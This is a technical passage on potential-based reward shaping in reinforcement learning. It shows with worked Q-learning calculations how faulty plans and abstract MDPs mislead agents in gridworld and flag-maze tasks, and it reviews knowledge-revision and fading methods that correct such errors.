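In the version with raised starting values, all 200 entries for the room start at 3. The first update for a move within the room changes an entry to 3 + 0.1 × (0.99 × 3 − 3) = 2.997, which is 0.999 times its old value. If all entries fall together, each further update also multiplies them by 0.999. Leaving the room is worth 0.99 × 2 = 1.98, so the agent has no lasting reason to leave until the other entries have fallen to 1.98. Since 3 × 0.999⁴¹⁵ is about 1.98, this takes about 415 updates of every entry, or 83,000 moves.

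The correct move also gets a lower value than the others after its first try. In the version with shaping rewards, a move within the room earns 0.99 × 3 − 3 = −0.03. If the region outside has a potential of 2, leaving earns 0.99 × 2 − 3 = −1.02. After one try each, the entry for leaving is −0.102 and the entry for an ordinary move is −0.003. Except by a random move, the agent does not try the exit again until the other entries have fallen to the same level, which takes about 35 updates of each, or 7,000 moves.

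The number of updates per entry is roughly log(potential / value of leaving) / (α(1 − γ)). The next table shows the effect of changing one condition of the example at a time.

| Condition | Updates per entry | Moves |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 415 | 83,000 |
| Potential of 6 | 1,108 | 222,000 |
| Room of 100 cells | 415 | 332,000 |
| Cost of 0.01 per move | 298 | 60,000 |
| Learning rate of 0.5 | 83 | 17,000 |
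| Discount of 0.9 | 51 | 10,000 |

A discount close to 1 slows the correction because each move gives the agent little evidence that the expected reward isn't coming. A penalty for each move speeds it up because the agent accumulates penalties as it wanders around the room.

This idealised calculation assumes that all entries receive the same number of updates. An agent that always picks the highest entry evens them out to some extent, but a single rarely updated entry can keep the values of its cell and the neighbouring cells high. The example also holds the values outside the room fixed. If the agent has barely explored the region outside and still values it at 1, the entries in the room must fall to 0.99, which takes 1,108 updates each. Random moves and the end of an episode take the agent out of the room earlier, but most of the high estimates remain, so the agent goes back in when it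 next comes near.

In a task like the flag maze, the agent may have to correct the same error many times. The Q-table has separate entries for each set of collected flags, and a false door in the abstract MDP can raise V̄ in the same room for many of these sets. What the agent learns about the room while holding no flags does not lower its estimates for that room when it holds flag C.

### Four faulty plans

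An error in the abstraction can make the potential too high or too low, make it rise along a longer route than necessary, or stop it from rising for something the agent needs. Grzes and Kudenko tested four faulty plans in their flag maze, using SARSA and DynaQ, which also updates its values from simulated moves.

| Error | Effect on the potential | SARSA | DynaQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| The plan leaves out a real door from room E to room B | Rises along an unnecessarily long route | No apparent problem | No apparent problem |
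| The plan uses a door from E to B that does not exist | Next step lies behind a wall | Destructive | Close to the optimum |
| The planner does not know about flag B | No rise for taking flag B | No better than the plan | Better than the plan, but only with plan-based shaping |
| The plan collects the flags in a poor order | Rises along an unnecessarily long route | No better than the plan | Better than the plan, but only with composed shaping |

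Leaving out the door did no harm because both rooms were on the plan. In this version of the plan, the agent reaches step 6 after taking the two flags in room E, and step 9 when it enters room B. Going through the unlisted door therefore earns it a shaping reward of 0.99 × 9 − 6 = 2.91, compared with 0.93 for the next planned step. The agent still has to find the door by chance, but the plan already takes it to the room with the door.

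The nonexistent door was much worse for SARSA, and the calculation with the 25-cell room does not fully explain why. Under the *last* rule, the agent keeps its potential when it leaves the plan, so room C and hall B look as good as room E even before room E's value falls. The potential even starts rising again once the agent enters room B with the right flags, but it gives no guidance on the way there, through room C and hall B. From hall B the agent could just as well head for room D and leave the maze with fewer flags. Grzes and Kudenko do not investigate the cause, but SARSA had already shown a tendency to settle on short routes to the exit.

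With DynaQ, plan-based shaping still did better than no shaping or shaping based on a count of flags, despite the nonexistent door. If the designer listed a flag by mistake, a similar problem would arise, since the agent could never complete the step of picking it up.

The planner that was given no information about flag B planned for the other five. The agent loses no extra potential by taking flag B, so it can in principle still discover the flag. But if the mapping f records flag B, an agent that has taken it has a set of flags that matches no later step of the plan. Its potential then stops rising, and it has to finish the task without guidance.

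For the poor order, Grzes and Kudenko merged the two halls and used a plan that collected the flags in the order B, A, C, E, F, D, which required more walking than necessary. The composed potential also counts flags, so it gives the agent some reward for taking a nearby flag early, which may be why it helped here. It also rewards taking the forgotten flag, so by the same reasoning it should have helped in that case too, but there only the purely plan-based potential did better than the plan.

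Grzes and Kudenko conclude that plan-based shaping remains the best of their methods even when the plan has errors, although the agent does not always reach the optimum. They consider this acceptable if the goal is a reasonable policy in a reasonable time. They describe most of these tests in a few sentences and show a graph only for the missing door, so the size of the losses is unclear. In particular, it is unclear from the word "destructive" whether SARSA did worse than it did without shaping, when it collected one flag.

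### Why simulated moves help

SARSA can lower the overrated room's estimates only while the agent is in that room. DynaQ can also lower them while the agent is elsewhere, by replaying recorded moves. If DynaQ made twenty simulated updates for every real move, all of them in the 25-cell room, the correction would take about 4,000 real moves instead of 83,000. In practice, the simulated updates are spread over all the states the agent has visited, so the saving for any one room is smaller.

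As with the correct plan, simulation spreads the value of a rare success, such as a chance walk from room E through room C and hall B into room B. Grzes and Kudenko note that in a deterministic environment, making each transition once is enough. In the test with the forgotten flag, they credit simulated updates with spreading the information about flag B.

But the agent can only simulate moves it has already made, so its learned model leaves out any exit it hasn't used and any flag it hasn't found.

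### Regions rated too low

The agent tends to visit a region whose estimated value is too high, and those visits correct the error, but it stays away from a region whose estimated value is too low. Suppose an abstract MDP leaves out the only door to a short route, so that V̄ is 0 everywhere behind the door, where the true value is 0.9. On the near side, the potential is 0.6, which is the correct value for the long route that the model includes.

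In the raised-start version, the entry for stepping through the door begins at 0.6, like the other entries in that cell. The agent tries it once, and the entry falls to 0.6 + 0.1 × (0.99 × 0 − 0.6) = 0.54. The entry for the move along the long route stays at about 0.6, so the agent usually takes that move from then on. With four actions and a five per cent chance of a random move, it steps through the door about once in eighty visits to the cell.

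Even then, the agent is unlikely to get far. All entries behind the door start at zero, but stepping back leads to a cell worth 0.6. Taking that step once raises its entry to about 0.06, which is then the highest there. Until the agent reaches the goal by the short route, the only values that spread into the region come from the door, and they favor going back out. Replaying these moves does not help, because it only spreads the same values further.

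This kind of error can also go unnoticed. When an agent is trapped in an overrated room, the learning curve shows that it earns nothing. But an agent that avoids the short route still reaches the goal by the long one, so its curve rises and levels off as it would after successful training. The designer can't tell from the curve that a better policy exists without knowing the length of the best route from another source.

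The missing door in the flag maze led to a room with a high potential, so it did not cause this problem. The danger is greater when the abstraction omits a whole region or that region's only connection to the goal. Abstract values are more vulnerable to this than a plan with the *last* rule.

Whether a potential is too low also depends on the task's rewards. If every move gives a reward of −1, all values before the goal are negative, so a region with a potential of zero looks better than it is and the agent will explore it. Müller and Kudenko observe that such rewards can act like optimistic starting values and make exploration more systematic. In their grid with a reward of −1 per step, some runs with a badly matched potential began to improve towards the end of training.

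### Longer plans with early mistakes

Müller, Berg and Kudenko (2023), in *Using Incomplete and Incorrect Plans to Shape Reinforcement Learning*, tested faulty plans in tasks where the agent receives a reward only at the end of a long sequence of actions. They compared the usual linear plan-based potential with the exponential form that Müller and Kudenko later adopted from the journal version of this work:

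Φ(s) = R × b^step(s) / b^n

Here b is the base, R is the reward for reaching the goal, n is the number of steps in the plan, and step(s) is the highest step the agent has reached. The potential is zero in terminal states. The agent can skip a step and still gain potential when it reaches a later one.

The tests covered four kinds of faulty knowledge:

- In a small game based on Mario, the plan sends the agent down and up the same ladder, which breaks after one use. It also leaves out a tube that leads down and one of the two keys the agent needs.
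- In a household task, the plan calls for a key to open each door but does not specify which one.
- A longer household plan adds ten useless steps in the first room, which lead the agent to a key that opens nothing.
- In a task based on Minecraft, the plan says to collect four pieces of wood before crafting anything, but the agent can carry only one.

All learners had 500,000 steps, and each result is an average over ten runs. The comparison also included ASGRL, a hierarchical learner that trains separate policies for getting from one subgoal to the next.

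| Task | No plan | ASGRL | Linear potential | Exponential potential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mario | Reliable | Usually slightly better | Usually slightly better | Usually slightly better |
| Household | Reliable in 40% of runs | More reliable than no plan | Reliable | Reliable and faster |
| Household, ten extra steps | Same task as above | Slightly slower than with the short plan | Never succeeded | Best success rate |
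| Minecraft | Never succeeded | Never succeeded | One unreliable success, near the end | Reliable in all runs after 150,000 steps |

With the linear potential, adding ten useless steps to the plan turned reliable success into complete failure. Policy invariance held in both cases, but with the longer plan the training budget ran out before the agents learned the task. Some agents learned the household task without any plan, so with this potential, having no plan was better than having the long one.

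Müller and colleagues explain the failure by calculating how long the gain from a new step outweighs the small losses on the moves that follow. The total stays positive for at most

log_γ [Φ(s) / Φ(s')] − 1

further moves, where s and s' are the states before and after the new step. With γ = 0.99 and the linear potential, the agent has 67 moves after going from step 1 to step 2, but only 8 after going from step 10 to step 11. Useless steps at the beginning push the useful ones to higher numbers, where the agent has little time to find the next step before the net reward becomes negative. With the exponential potential and the base of 32 used in the experiments, it has 343 moves after every step.

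The exponential potential also makes errors in the plan's early steps almost irrelevant. In a plan of sixteen steps with a goal reward of 1, step 10 has a potential of about one billionth. The agent can still respond to such small numbers if its table starts at zero, because ε-greedy depends only on which entry is highest. But if the first ten steps are useless, the agent has almost nothing to unlearn.

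In both tasks where the linear potential failed, the damaging errors came early in the plan. An error near the end could have a very different effect under the exponential potential, which is about 0.03 at step 15 of the sixteen-step plan and 1 at step 16. If step 16 were a useless place near the start, it would attract the agent far more strongly than all the correct steps before it. These experiments support the exponential potential for plans whose last steps are reliable, but they don't show how well it works when those steps are wrong.

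A plan can also stop before it reaches the goal. *Extracting Heuristics from Large Language Models for Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports that language models consistently failed to produce plans that reached the goal when asked for them directly in simplified versions of short tasks. Shaping with these incomplete plans was ineffective, possibly because the potential is highest where the plan ends, so the agent has no guidance beyond that point and some reason to stay near it.

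### A correct automaton can also mislead

A potential can be unhelpful even when the facts in its abstraction are right. In *RECREG*, Goodall and Belardinelli (2026) trained agents to collect rewards without breaking a safety rule. An automaton tracks how close the agent is to a violation, and a backup policy takes over when the agent's chosen action looks too risky. The backup policy learns from costs instead of rewards, with a cost of 1 for a violation.

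In one gridworld, Goodall and Belardinelli shaped this cost with two potentials calculated from the same automaton. One came from value iteration and was higher in automaton states closer to a violation, so approaching a violation raised the cost. The other was the length of the shortest path back to the automaton's initial state, which encouraged the agent to return there quickly.

The potential from value iteration made learning somewhat unstable, and the agent settled on a suboptimal policy. The potential based on the path back made learning more stable and led to the optimal policy. The contrast was greater for QL-λ, a simpler method that subtracts a fixed multiple of the cost from the reward. With the value-iteration potential, QL-λ collapsed to the safest possible policy and collected no reward. With the path-back potential, its safety and task performance improved.

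Goodall and Belardinelli do not isolate the cause. For QL-λ, they suggest that small changes in the cost can upset the balance between safety and reward. This is plausible because the cost of a violation in this gridworld is multiplied by ten, while reaching a coloured cell earns 1. If the program also multiplies the shaping term by ten, a difference of 0.1 in potential matters as much as reaching a coloured cell.

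This would not explain why the other potential helped, since its values differ by whole steps. The two potentials differ in scale and in what they measure, and the experiment does not vary these separately. The discounts may also conflict, because the theory for the backup policy does not discount anything before a violation, while the shaping term uses γ. If the program follows both definitions, the potentials no longer cancel, and every move in a state with potential Φ lowers the total cost by (1 − γ)Φ. But this too would affect both potentials.

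Goodall and Belardinelli also describe the test inconsistently. The automaton has 22 states in the ablation study but 4 in the description of the environment, for the same rule. The result shows that the choice of values for a task automaton can matter a great deal in one gridworld, but it does not show how learners cope with a faulty automaton, which they did not test.

### When it is better to ignore the abstraction

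An abstraction that may be wrong is more useful when the agent is unlikely to succeed without it. In the Mario task, Q-learning without a plan reliably found the goal within 250,000 steps, so even a good plan could save only part of that time. In the eight-room maze, ordinary Q-learning did not converge within its training budget, and Cipollone and colleagues found that even an abstract model with serious errors guided the agent better than uninformed exploration.

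Their errors were also easier to correct than the one in the 25-cell room. That maze's discount was 0.98, so each update at the same learning rate would remove twice as large a share of the error, and the false values were no higher than the reward for reaching the goal.

A designer can make a similar estimate before training by taking the largest room that depends on an uncertain door and multiplying its number of state-action pairs by the number of updates per entry. The result is roughly how many updates the agent would waste if the abstraction were wrong. If that is a large share of the planned training, and the agent has a fair chance of finding the goal by itself, it is safer to leave the abstraction out. The case for leaving it out is stronger if the room is close to the start, where the agent encounters it in every episode, or if the learner uses each move for only one update.

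The estimate does not cover regions that the abstraction rates too low. A designer who suspects that the model omits important routes can use a constant potential, which does not rank those routes below the others. The agent then explores more slowly, but without a bias against the best path.

Often the designer can simply ignore the doubtful part of the abstraction. A designer who is unsure whether a door exists can give the rooms on either side the same potential, so that the agent gains nothing by waiting at a wall. The Venture abstraction likewise provides no shaping in the rooms with monsters.

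## Can an agent find and correct the errors in its abstraction?

A designer can leave out a doubtful fact only if they know it is doubtful. The agent can often check more easily, because it moves through the rooms that the abstraction describes. *Overcoming incorrect knowledge in plan-based reward shaping* (Efthymiadis, Devlin and Kudenko, 2016) describes a program that compares the agent's experience with the facts behind its plan, deletes the false ones and plans again. The paper calls this knowledge revision.

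### From a missing flag to a new plan

The program keeps a confidence value for each flag in the plan. Efthymiadis and colleagues define it as the agent's successes in finding the flag divided by its failures. But in their worked example one success and no failures give a confidence of 1, so they probably mean the share of episodes in which the agent found the flag. The procedure has four steps:

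1. After each episode, the program updates the confidence values and marks every flag whose value is below 0.3.
2. When the agent next enters the room where a marked flag should be, it stops learning and searches the room.
3. If the agent finds the flag, the program resets the confidence value and learning resumes.
4. If the search fails, the program deletes the flag from the planner's facts at the end of the episode and computes a new plan.

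In the example, the maze contains only flag A, in room A, but the designer has also listed a flag C in room C. In the nine-step plan, the agent goes through hall B to room C (step 2), takes flag C (step 3), and only then goes back for flag A. Every step from the third onwards includes flag C, so the agent's potential can never rise above 2, and the agent gains nothing for entering room A or taking flag A.

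Suppose the agent happens to pick up flag A in the first episode. Flag A then has a confidence of 1 and flag C a confidence of 0. In the second episode, the agent searches room C and finds nothing. The new plan is to enter room A, take flag A, return to hall A and go to room D. From the third episode on, the potential rises as soon as the agent enters room A.

### What a search costs

The search is exhaustive. In each cell, the agent tries an action it has not yet tried there. When it has tried them all, or has walked out of the room, the simulator moves it to the last cell that still has an untried action. Each move and each jump counts as one time step, which keeps the comparison with other agents fair. The program makes no learning updates during the search, so that the random moves do not affect the Q-table.

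Efthymiadis describes a six-by-six room as a graph with 36 cells and 60 connections between them, but the agent tries all four actions in every cell, so a complete search takes 144 moves plus the jumps. That is still few moves compared with ordinary learning. In the 25-cell room with eight actions and a false door, unlearning the high values took about 83,000 moves, while trying every action once would take 200 moves plus the jumps.

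Real flags cause some unnecessary searches. Early in training, the agent finds few flags of any kind, so confidence in most real flags also falls below 0.3. Each of these flags then needs a search before the program treats it as real again.

Once the program has a new plan, the agent's value estimates change immediately. An entry in a shaped Q-table estimates Q* − Φ, so an entry of 0 in a state with a potential of 3 gives a value estimate of 3. If the revision lowers the potential to 2, the estimate falls to 2 without another visit to the state. This works less well if the agent has already corrected the entry through experience. An entry of −1 was right under the old potential, since 3 − 1 = 2, but under the new one it gives an estimate of 1, which is too low. Revising the plan early therefore saves more learning than revising it late.

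### Tests with false and missing facts

Efthymiadis and colleagues tested the method in the flag maze with plans that included one, two or three nonexistent flags. The agents used SARSA with eligibility traces, a learning rate of 0.1 and a discount of 0.99. They did ten runs of 50,000 episodes with each faulty plan.

Without revision, the agent never reached the performance of an agent with a correct plan during the experiment. With revision, it did so after a few hundred episodes. Further tests with up to eight nonexistent flags gave similar results.

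Efthymiadis repeated the comparison in his thesis with thirty runs and added an agent without shaping, which did worst. A plan with false flags was therefore better than no plan in this test, although the nonexistent door in the 2008 experiments had been destructive for SARSA.

The 2016 article covers only superfluous flags. *Overcoming Erroneous Domain Knowledge in Plan-Based Reward Shaping* (Efthymiadis, Devlin and Kudenko, 2013) had already dealt with flags missing from the plan. If the agent picks up an unlisted flag, the program adds it to the planner's facts at the end of the episode and plans again. This needs no search because the agent has already picked up the flag, but the agent must first find it by chance.

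Efthymiadis also tested both kinds of revision in StarCraft. Some plans called for two to five extra units or buildings that the agent could not produce, such as medics and marines. Others left out necessary buildings, such as the Barracks and the Starport. He saved the planner's output during training, which shows roughly when the corrections happened.

| Task | Error in the plan | First revision | Facts correct |
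|---|---|---|---|
| Flag maze | Nonexistent flags | Episode 50 | Episode 400 |
| Flag maze | Missing flags | Episode 100 | Episode 600 |
| StarCraft | Impossible units or buildings | Game 50 | Game 350 |
| StarCraft | Missing buildings | Game 30 | Game 200 |

In all four cases, the agent with revision performed nearly as well as an agent with a correct plan. But a StarCraft run lasted only 500 games, so an agent with impossible units in its plan had fully correct facts for less than a third of the run.

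The maze tests also favoured the method, because the program checked only the facts about flags and the designers had put errors only in those facts. A program that also had to check every door would need more searches.

### Where the search fails

The method assumes a static world. If someone placed a flag in a room after the agent had searched it, the program would already have deleted the flag and would restore it only if the agent happened to pick it up. The jumps also require a simulator that can return the agent to an earlier state. Efthymiadis and colleagues suggest that a physical robot could instead use its sensors and first search places its camera cannot see.

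Trying each action once is enough only if actions always have the same outcome. If a move goes in the intended direction 80 per cent of the time, the agent needs three tries to have a more than 99 per cent chance of going that way at least once. If it tries each move only once, it could miss a real flag, and the program would delete a true fact.

Efthymiadis notes a further limit: exhaustive search becomes impractical in large domains, where he suggests that skipping verification may be better. He also notes that the method cannot repair a plan whose steps are in a poor order, because the facts behind such a plan may all be true.

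### Revising an abstract MDP

For abstract MDPs, Efthymiadis and colleagues replaced the search with a gradual update in 2015. Each transition from z to z' has a probability P̄, which starts at 1 if the designer fully trusts it. After every episode, the program changes it as follows:

- If the agent made the transition during the episode, P̄ ← P̄ + α(1 − P̄).
- If it did not, P̄ ← P̄ + α(0 − P̄).

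The program adds each new transition to the model and gives it a probability of 1. It then solves the model again and uses the new V̄ for shaping. The agent needs no jumps or separate checking phase, and the same update applies to false flags, missing rooms and unreliable moves. However, the program must solve the whole abstract MDP after every episode.

With α = 0.1, the probability of a transition that the agent never makes falls to 0.35 after ten episodes and to about 0.005 after fifty. This quickly removes false doors, but it also removes real doors that the agent does not use. A doorway that always works but that the agent uses in half of its episodes ends up with a probability of around 0.5, because the probability measures how often the agent makes a transition rather than how reliable the transition is. A neglected route therefore loses value, which makes the agent less likely to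 try it.

Efthymiadis acknowledges that this update could remove true facts but reports that it did not happen in his experiments. The final models had values close to those of the correct ones. This is surprising in the flag maze, because most transitions there involve sets of flags that the agent rarely holds, so the formula would reduce their probabilities to almost zero. A safer rule would lower a probability only when the agent had tried the transition and failed, similar to how Marthi's sampling phase records the outcomes of options.

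The tests in the flag maze used thirty runs of 50,000 episodes. Including two to six nonexistent flags in the model did no harm, even without revision. Revision helped when the model lacked one to three flags, and helped most when it also had false flags, misplaced flags and wrong connections between rooms. Some of these models contained no correct facts, yet on average the agents reached about the same level as agents with a correct model.

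A second set of tests used a problem from the industrial partner QinetiQ, in which a simulated drone had to find a villain in a building. Finding the villain brought a reward of 1,000, and being caught brought −50 and ended the episode. Off the safe route, the chance of detection was 40 to 60 per cent in rooms and 70 to 90 per cent in corridors. Each faulty model had two to five errors of each kind, such as a missing room, a nonexistent corridor or a detection probability of zero in every corridor.

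In all four buildings, the agent with revision quickly came to perform about as well as an agent with a correct model. Without revision, the agent took around 1,000 episodes to reach that level in three of the buildings, and in the fourth it needed more than 4,000 episodes before it began to improve. The agent without shaping found no good policy within the 3,000 episodes shown. After 15,000 episodes, all the agents performed equally well.

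Mason (2018) adds knowledge revision to a method that uses an abstract MDP to restrict the agent's actions. Errors in the abstract MDP are more serious there than in shaping, because the agent cannot learn from an action that the MDP forbids, whereas shaping can only discourage the action.

### A second potential as insurance

Designers can also guard against errors without trying to find them, for example by adding a second, simpler potential to the first. The sum of two potentials is also a potential, so policy invariance still holds. Grzes and Kudenko do this in their composed potential, which adds the number of flags to the plan step.

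In the maze with the nonexistent flag C, suppose the agent has reached step 2 of the plan and then takes flag A. With the plan alone, taking the flag earns a shaping reward of 0.99 × 2 − 2 = −0.02. With the flag count added, it earns 0.99 × 3 − 2 = 0.97. So the agent still gets some guidance after the plan has stalled, although nothing rewards it for entering room A.

This protects the agent when the first potential stops rising, but not when that potential is too high in the wrong place. In the 25-cell room, the potential is 3 inside and 2 outside. A flag count does not change when the agent walks out, so leaving still looks like a loss of 1.

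In Grzes and Kudenko's tests with DynaQ, the flag count helped with one faulty plan but not with another. None of their four faulty plans included a nonexistent flag, the error for which the count should help most.

However, the second potential has errors of its own. Flag D is beside the exit, and a flag count rewards the agent for taking it first, which makes the short route more attractive. If the designer gives the count a large weight, it can override a correct plan.

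### Fading the shaping out

The designer can also fade the potential by multiplying it by a weight that falls from 1 to 0 during training. Devlin and Kudenko's result for changing potentials covers this under the usual conditions. The designer doesn't need to know where the error is, and fading eventually removes every kind of false attraction from the shaping rewards. When the weight is 0.1, the shaping reward for leaving the 25-cell room is −0.102 instead of −1.02.

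But the Q-table still contains what the agent learned earlier. After the agent tries the exit once with the shaping at full strength, the entry for leaving is already lower than the entries for other moves. If the designer now switches the shaping off, moves within the room no longer lose reward, so their entries stop falling. The agent then leaves only when a random move takes it through the exit. Fading the shaping also cannot reveal a flag or a door that the abstraction omits.

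Correct guidance also fades. In the flag maze, an agent that loses its shaping before it has learned the full route may settle for collecting flag D and exiting, as SARSA did without a plan. Even an agent that has learned the route has to adjust its table as the potential changes, which can temporarily distort its estimates. The adjustment is large in this maze because the potential is as high as 600.

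None of the knowledge revision experiments included an agent with a fading potential, so they don't show how fast to fade it or whether such an agent would have recovered from a false flag sooner. The case for fading is stronger when the shaping rewards depart from the usual formula, as they do in Q\*Bert, because removing such rewards restores the original task.
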